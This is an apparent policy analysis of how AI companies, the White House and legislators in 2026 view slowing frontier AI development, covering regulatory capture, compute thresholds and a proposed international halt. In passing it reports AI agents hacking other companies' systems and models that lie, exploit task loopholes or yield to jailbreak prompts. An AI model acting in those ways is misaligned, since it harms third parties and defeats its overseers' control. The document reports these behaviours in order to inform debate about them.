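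Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators in September but did not want a few leading laboratories to run the effort. He asked for broad representation from other companies, countries and academic fields. He did not sign the White House accord later that month, so its deadlines do not apply to Microsoft.

### xAI

Musk reposted Amodei's September essay with the words "Dario is right", and later wrote that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time". His support for the 2023 pause letter and California's SB 1047 confirms this. But he trusts government less than Amodei does. In a summer 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he said that officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a company should release a model. He suggested that competitors examine each new model for a week or two instead,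 because they would have an incentive to keep one another honest.

Competitors have the skill to find problems, but they would have a reason to exaggerate them, and an early look at a rival's model is commercially valuable. Their review, like any check made only before release, would come too late for an incident such as the Hugging Face attack.

There is little evidence yet that Musk's endorsement has changed what xAI does. In mid-September Huamani named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators. Two weeks later xAI signed the White House accord, which commits it to hiring an external auditor. But Meta and Nvidia signed the same accord after opposing a slowdown, so signing it is weak evidence that a company wants to slow down. Another reason to wait for action is that Musk founded xAI within months of signing the 2023 letter.

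### Meta and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September that each company should secure its own models and that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He wrote on X that every lab has a duty to go only as fast as it can "train its models safely", and an incentive to do so, partly because it faces "significant liability" if AI causes harm. He added that every lab can act on that incentive, and cited Meta's delay of one of its own models.

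Zuckerberg therefore accepts that a company may need to slow down, but sees no need for companies to do so together. His argument works best when an injured party can identify the company responsible and that company can pay for the damage. Liability is a weaker incentive against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. His argument also assumes that a company that wants to make its models safe knows how to do so. Meta's disclosure that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems gives some reason to doubt this.

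Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further, saying, "The market forces are already there — we don't need any new laws." He added that innovation and safety can go together, and thought each company should pace itself until it was confident that it had something the market would appreciate. But the paying customers who make up the market cannot directly judge what a developer does with a model before release.

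Huang resigned on 12 November but was back as chief executive when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports that he returned at Trump's insistence. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had called him during his absence. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Vance offered to assure Nvidia's board that Huang's return would not endanger national security.

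The hearing dealt with American export controls, which bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described smuggling, the use of intermediaries in other countries, and Chinese developers who gain remote access to chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Huang acknowledged that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

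Huang did not ask the senators to drop the controls. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government "sets policy" and that Nvidia has to comply. He said the company had appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

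Huang also told the committee that the supply chain is so complicated that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where Nvidia's chips end up. If he is right, an international limit on AI development would be hard to verify by counting chips. But Nvidia had an interest in describing its chips as hard to track, because senators were asking why it had not done more.

### The EU code of practice

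Some of these differences were visible in the summer of 2025, when the European Commission invited companies to sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means.

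The Commission's list of 1 August 2025 included most of the frontier developers, as well as Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral, but not Nvidia.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | Reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed the whole code | It hoped the code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but warned that the rules could slow development and expose trade secrets |
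| Microsoft | Signed the whole code | Before signing, its president, Brad Smith, welcomed the EU AI Office's direct engagement with industry |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Signed the whole code | Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability; OpenAI presented its signature as part of its commitment to Europe |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | It supported AI safety but said other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far |
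| Meta | Refused to sign | Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

xAI's partial signature is better evidence of Musk's position than his post about Amodei, because the company separated the safety duties from the rest and accepted them. Those duties include assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Meta's refusal is consistent with what Zuckerberg said a year later. Google's complaint that European rules could slow development sits a little awkwardly beside Hassabis's support for pacing, although a company can object to delays for ordinary products and still want more time to make frontier models safe. The code itself sets no speed limit, so a company could sign it and oppose a slowdown without contradiction.

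### Why the companies differ

Huamani and Chan identify competition and the profit motive as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown. It is harder to show that a particular company's business led to its stance. The table separates what the companies have said or done from commercial motives that are plausible but only inferred.

| Company | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis called for urgent action two months before Amodei's essay | Income from advertising and cloud computing makes a delayed model easier to afford |
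| Meta | Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI than some of his peers and prefers that each company act alone | Strict release rules would weigh heavily on a company that has published open-weight models |
| Microsoft | Its agreement with OpenAI restricted its own AI development until October 2025; Suleyman wrote about containment before the September debate | As a late starter, it would lose influence if the leading developers wrote the rules |
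| xAI | Musk has warned about AI for years and doubts officials' technical judgment | A slowdown could give a smaller developer time to catch up, and reviews by competitors would let it examine their models |
| Nvidia | Huang says that market forces are enough; export controls restrict sales to China | Slower training would reduce demand for its chips |

The inference about Meta rests on the fact that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A law that let the government reverse a release would have little effect on copies already downloaded, so regulators would probably demand more proof of safety beforehand. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that users can download and customise, because the altered versions may have few guardrails.

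Neither a company's line of business nor its competitive position predicts its stance very well. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, yet they took opposite sides in September. Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers, so they share some of Nvidia's interest in growing demand, but both speak in favour of rules. A company that is behind might welcome a slowdown as a chance to catch up, or oppose it for fear of never catching up.

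The leaders' beliefs about risk match their stances more closely. Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk had warned about the dangers of advanced AI before September, whereas Zuckerberg is more optimistic and Huang trusts the market. This is weak evidence because it covers only five companies, and executives may come to believe what suits their business. Commercial interest may better explain the kind of oversight each company prefers. An industry-funded standards body would give Google some influence over testing, reviews by competitors would let xAI help judge its rivals, and Nadella's broader forum would keep the leading laboratories from deciding without Microsoft.

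## Why the White House rejects a mandated slowdown

President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the investor David Sacks have made most of the public case against a mandatory slowdown. They say it would endanger the American lead over China and delay the benefits of AI, and Sacks warns that developers would have to wait for official approval of new models. Vance and Sacks say a company that fears its own model can simply stop. Sacks also accuses the companies of wanting rules to hurt their rivals.

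Trump has called the danger a hoax, whereas Vance told reporters on 14 September that AI obviously carries risks and that the administration wants to "regulate smartly", under rules that Congress and the White House both accept. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, he still found it a little weird that frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them".

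Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He held that job when he made his first charges against Anthropic, in May and October 2025, but had left it before his statements of August to November 2026. In September, Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) described him as chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the president but does not make policy. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) called him a top Trump adviser on AI. His later statements show how people close to Trump think, but they are not official policy.

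### China and the cost of delay

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes Trump as saying that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants "to keep it that way". Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Sacks told CBS, "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead". An American law binds only companies under American jurisdiction, and the lead may be short. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. Two 60-day waiting periods would use up nearly all of that lead if American developers did no useful work while they waited.

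The same reasoning favours strict controls on chip exports, which slow China without slowing anyone in the United States. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and use the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously.

The administration has been less consistent. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of these had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals do not refute the argument about China, but they suggest that the administration will sometimes trade part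 of the lead for other benefits, which is what it accuses the advocates of pacing of doing. (Trump cast the call for a slowdown as a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.)

Delay also means losing benefits at home. Basu reports that Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. If he is even partly right, each month of delay loses whatever the next model would have contributed in that month, though it is hard to identify who has gone without. Economists have studied the same problem in drug regulation. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the stricter American drug-testing rules of 1962 cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing drugs than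 they gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the rules caused. Still, a regulator gets more blame for a harmful drug than for a useful one that arrives late, so it has a reason to be too slow. The comparison is weaker for the risks that worry Amodei, because a drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a swarm of agents could harm people who had never used the model.

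Vance made a related point about defence on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* reports him saying companies were desperate for tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and could not get them. Holding back a model can leave defenders weaker if attackers will soon have something similar. But Vance's complaint was about whom Anthropic chose to serve, and a law could delay general release while still giving defenders early access.

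### The "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 Sacks attacked the plan for a testing body modelled on FINRA, which both Amodei and Hassabis had backed. He called it a "DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports his argument that models would "get lined up in a queue", that aircraft and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win as a result. He also called "self-regulatory" a fig leaf, because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. This objection has some merit, since the plan would need a law behind it.

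Queues can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose an agency examines models one at a time and can complete an average of 12 a year, with both the arrivals and the length of each examination varying at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(12 − a) years, where a is the number of models that developers submit each year. With 6 submissions the average is two months, with 9 it is four months, and with 11 it is a full year, even though the examination still averages a month. A year's delay would matter more for AI than for aircraft, because a model may be out of date within months.

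By the same calculation, covering few models and paying for more examiners than the average workload needs would keep the queue short. Amodei's outline does some of this, since it applies only to developers at or near the frontier and lets the government license private testers. It would still need a rule for updates, because even a handful of developers could fill the queue if every minor revision counted as a new model. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but we can't estimate the length of this queue from it.

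On 7 November, four days after the Democrats' midterm victories, Sacks added a political objection. He predicted that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until developers had dealt with its concerns about "disinformation", creating a censorship state. Amodei's testers would look for dangers to national security and public safety, not for false opinions. Sacks would presumably answer that such limits erode, and an outline of principles cannot rule that out.

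The administration has already restricted access to models itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning and was given no specifics. Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos for companies and agencies, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute (cited in Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory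 Debt*).

The White House accepts that the government may stop a dangerous model but objects to a standing law that sets out when it must. The June order weakens the censorship argument, because an official who can block a model without giving specifics has more room for political abuse than an agency whose decisions a court can review. However, an approval office would examine every frontier model, whereas the June order was exceptional, which counts in favour of Sacks's view.

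### "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission"

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Sacks wrote on X that he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but he told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Vance said on *All-In*, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Sacks also told CBS that if Amodei could not show how his company would keep its models under control, he should "step aside" for another leader.

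The challenge is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some of their work without a law requiring it. It is also a better argument against the companies' sincerity than against regulation. Sacks welcomes a voluntary slowdown but fears that a slowdown would give China the lead. He can hold both views if he expects other American developers to keep going when one stops, but then the danger that made that company stop would remain.

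Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability, the duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. He told the companies that they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December. Amodei would keep liability too, so he and Sacks disagree only about whether it is enough on its own. Under Amodei's plan, InfoCom reports, a company that met every new safety requirement could still have to pay for the harm it caused.

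### The theory of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that regulated firms shape regulation to serve their own interests. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge after Amodei's September essay, and Bolt reports that he also warned of a cartel. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The two men's arguments don't fit together well, because if the rules would bankrupt the leading companies, those companies can't be asking for them to make money.

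If the leading developers would survive a slowdown, economics offers a reason they might support one. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation to get things they cannot secure for themselves, including subsidies, barriers to new firms, restrictions on substitute products and higher prices. A few large firms each gain enough to organise for such rules, while the losses are spread across millions of customers, who mostly lose too little to organise against them. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets existing practitioners limit the number of newcomers.

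Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they wanted less drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they wanted a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers gained quietly. In Yandle's account, the Baptists may be sincere and right about drink. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023 and cast the chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. The analogy fits AI awkwardly because the same company may sincerely want regulation for safety and also profit from it.

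Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. A large developer that sells 1 billion units of service pays 2 cents a unit. A small one that sells 10 million units pays $2 a unit and may have to raise its prices or leave the market. If the market price then rises by 5 cents and the large developer's sales stay the same, it takes in an extra $50 million and is $30 million better off after compliance costs.

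### Exemptions for small developers

Amodei's main defence, as Kahn reports, is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosure, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such an exemption changes the calculation considerably. The table again uses an assumed fixed cost of $20 million, and sets a large developer's revenue at $65 billion a year, the amount Anthropic was on course to earn as of August.

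| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 40% | None |

The exemption removes the burden on the smallest developer, the kind Sacks usually means when he warns about start-ups. It does not help the developer with $1 billion, whose burden as a share of revenue is about 65 times the leader's. A challenger of that size is also more likely than a small start-up to threaten the leaders.

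Other bills use computing power to decide which developers they cover. Utah's HB 286 covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Few small companies can spend that on one model today, but more will reach the threshold as chips get cheaper.

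The White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and the bill died in the state Senate. The bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, with the heaviest duties reserved for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Because it had no waiting period or approval queue, objections to a slowdown can't fully explain the administration's opposition, which also reflects its wish for a single national standard.

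Unlike a fixed compliance cost, a waiting period may hurt the company with the most sales the most, because it has the most revenue to lose from a late model. But a new developer with little cash may not survive two months without a product, while a leader can keep earning money from its existing models. Exempting developers with low revenue would avoid that problem, but it would let some of them release dangerous models without waiting. A law meant to address danger has to cover those developers too, which will sometimes help the incumbents.

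### Open-weight models and the stock market

Open-weight models limit how much leading developers could gain from American rules. Customers unwilling to pay higher prices can download a model and run it on their own or rented computers, and Chinese developers don't need an American licence to publish one. Rules that apply only to American developers would therefore tend to help foreign rivals. To profit from such rules, the leading developers would also have to get the government to restrict open-weight models, which would be the kind of control over a substitute that Stigler described.

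The charge of regulatory capture has most support over Chinese open-weight models. Tom's Hardware cites a July report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic, otherwise fierce rivals, were warning policymakers about powerful models of this kind. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the call for pacing "very suspicious", because it came as those models were undercutting American prices. She believes the companies have both genuine safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks the safety views are sincere, but he fears a "safety cartel". The companies do have a safety argument, since users can remove a downloaded model's refusals to answer harmful requests. If safety is the reason, the same test should apply to equally capable American open-weight models.

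Anthropic's stock-market listing gives investors a direct interest in the rules. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). New shareholders would benefit from anything that kept competitors out, but would lose from a delay that let competitors catch up. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the essay. But the shares were rebounding from a slide the week before, and Reuters had reported that day that the company was planning an announcement on encryption, so one day's price can't show whether investors expected the rules to help.

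The warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the company's prospectus are weak evidence too, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can be sued if they leave them out. And Amodei was asking the Senate for regulation in 2023, long before the listing and the recent pressure from open-weight models.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The leading developers mostly lobbied against safety laws in California, which one would not expect if such laws mainly protected them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups. Anthropic asked for weaker terms, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had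 asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

New York's RAISE Act, which also deals with safety plans and incident reports, followed a similar course. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that the fines in an early version could endanger smaller companies, which would be an odd concern if Anthropic wanted to burden them. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated terms closer to California's.

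AI money in the 2026 midterm campaign leaned further against state regulation:

- Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman were among its main backers. It chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress.
- Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees by February 2026, mostly for state races.
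- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These sums are from early in the campaign. Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI did not fund the committee. He nevertheless later signed the November statement asking for limits on superintelligence. A donor can consistently want common federal standards while opposing a different law in each state.

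This record is evidence against the idea that the leading developers as a group have been buying regulation. It doesn't rule out policy capture by Anthropic, which could still gain from rules that its rivals oppose, or by the opponents of regulation. A company can also capture policy by blocking rules, or by getting a weak federal law that displaces stricter state ones. Lau and colleagues note that the administration allowed the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Sacks also invests in technology companies, so a test based on financial interest would count against him too.

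### Telling capture from sincere concern

Supporters reply that the proposals would bind their own authors first. Anthropic has already delayed a model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At $65 billion a year, six weeks' revenue is about $7.5 billion. If the delay reduced that revenue by only 5%, Anthropic would lose about $370 million, many times the compliance cost assumed above. But the 5% is a guess, and a delay also postpones training expenses. UA.News reports that smaller internal research has continued during the pause, which makes up for part of the lost time.

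A self-interested argument can still be sound. Whether smoke alarms should be compulsory depends on the number of fires, even if a manufacturer of smoke alarms campaigns for the law. Vance seems to accept that Amodei is sincere. He said that everyone he knows tells him Amodei is earnest, and that "it's not about regulatory capture". In May 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but complained that no evidence justified the level of alarm.

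A company's motives are hard to observe, but its choices give some evidence when safety and profit conflict. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would probably resist exemptions for small developers, ask for a federal law that cancelled stricter state laws, and treat government approval as a defense against lawsuits. Amodei has publicly taken the opposite position on all three. Anthropic's private requests would be better evidence, because it is easy to state principles in public. Its record there is thin, since it has so far lobbied for less than Amodei proposes.

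Congress may soon provide a clearer test of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than it and would require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. These duties would fall mainly on the leading developers, which use AI most heavily in their own research. The charge will be harder to sustain if Anthropic and OpenAI lobby for those provisions and accept outside auditors they don't choose. Sacks will have much better evidence than he has now if the companies support the bill in general while their lobbyists try to remove the audits or to add restrictions on open-weight models without any basis in measured danger.

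## Why some legislators, employees and researchers want stricter limits

Some critics think pacing would slow AI far too little, whereas the White House thinks it would slow American AI too much. These critics include Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, some of the leading developers' staff, and researchers who have drafted an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. They argue mainly that nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a more capable model will be dangerous, so developers should stop before they train it.

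### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Between the two dates, the sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence. The definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The later definition, which appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. An AI that only equalled people at most work would have been illegal under the first definition but seems to be legal under the second.

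The later definition also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Neither part of the definition depends on whether people can control the system. Sanders has described superintelligence as AI that operates beyond human control, but his bill would also outlaw systems that their makers could control.

The pause on advanced AI is easier to apply because it uses a numerical threshold. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public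 deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The length of the pause would be unpredictable. Presidents nominate the heads of cabinet departments, so a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing people who would quickly write lenient rules.

Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Deception may be the hardest of these to write into law. Some models already lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so the ban, read literally, might cover products now on sale. But according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a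 company could sometimes keep a model by fixing it.

The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that this would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law, and that the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

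The bill has very little chance in the present Congress. Republicans control it, and its members have struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. They want Democrats to make it a priority if the party controls both chambers, though Trump could still veto it. Some safety campaigners also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but thought a "more measured approach" was necessary.

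### Dissent inside the companies

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Two months later, Amodei gave his essay nearly the same title. In late November, Axios reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models.

A few employees have supported the Sanders–Casar bill by name. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

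These statements deserve some weight because employees may see models and incidents before the public does. They are also unlikely to be motivated by self-interest, since employees often hold shares in their company and would lose money from a ban. But the few who chose to speak can't show how common the view is among thousands of staff, and knowing today's models well doesn't prove that someone can forecast extinction.

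On 3 September Sanders's office complained that the companies had promised to pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and had taken no "meaningful steps" to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some work, but neither has stopped for as long as the bill would probably require.

### The objection to judging models one at a time

Amodei's plan lets development continue unless an assessment, a test or a missing safeguard gives the authorities a reason to intervene. In an essay reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that this approach will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's potential dangers. A licence might then do harm by giving companies official approval to continue as before.

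Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". That slightly overstates the problem, since a 90-day wait would set a minimum time between generations.

A limit on training avoids some of these difficulties, because the authorities can estimate how much computing power a model will need before anyone builds it. They can test its behaviour only once it exists, when its developer may already be using it or have lost control of a copy. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. A cap would stop some large but harmless models and miss a small, dangerous one that used a better method.

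### A draft agreement to halt development

The most detailed plan for stopping comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades.

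Some researchers who want stricter limits start with how developers train models. Training automatically adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the result why a model made a choice or how it will act in unfamiliar conditions. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or following prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. These researchers expect alignment to be much harder for a superintelligence, and a failure there could be permanent. Published tests support their claims about current models, but their conclusion about superintelligence is a judgement that they acknowledge they do not fully defend.

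They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has himself given a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. These figures are good evidence that informed people are worried, but they can't be checked against any record because nobody has built a superintelligence.

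Scher and colleagues also think a halt has to be global. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. An agreement between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the same point. By this reasoning, the Sanders–Casar bill would gain little time unless its instruction to seek international agreements succeeded.

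The two countries would therefore lead a coalition that limits the number of operations used to train a new model. The table compares the agreement's thresholds with those in American bills, using the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for Utah's bill, which are plausible for Nvidia's H100.

| Training operations | Approximate cost | Time on 16 chips | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $14,000 | 18 days | Agreement: approval and monitoring above this level |
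| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 5 years | Agreement: prohibition above this level |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 50 years | Sanders–Casar bill: pause from this level |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 500 years | Utah's HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act: safety duties above this level |

The agreement would be strict by present standards. Training two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took an estimated four and five times as many operations, respectively, as the upper threshold allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

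Inspectors would check compliance by monitoring chips. Coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low because, as the table shows, a hidden group of that size would need about five years to reach the upper threshold. Jensen Huang's testimony suggests that locating the chips may be harder than monitoring them.

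The most unusual term is a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspections, though the coalition would allow work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. The ban is needed because research reduces the computation required to build capable AI. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after four years a developer could get the ability that now takes 10^24 operations with about 1.2 × 10^22, and 16 chips could do the work in about three weeks. A single discovery can also speed up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have provided about two years' worth of such progress. The coalition would use interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people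 with the necessary skills.

A country that broke the rules or refused to join could face sanctions and eventually action to disrupt its projects. Restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a long record of success and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence.

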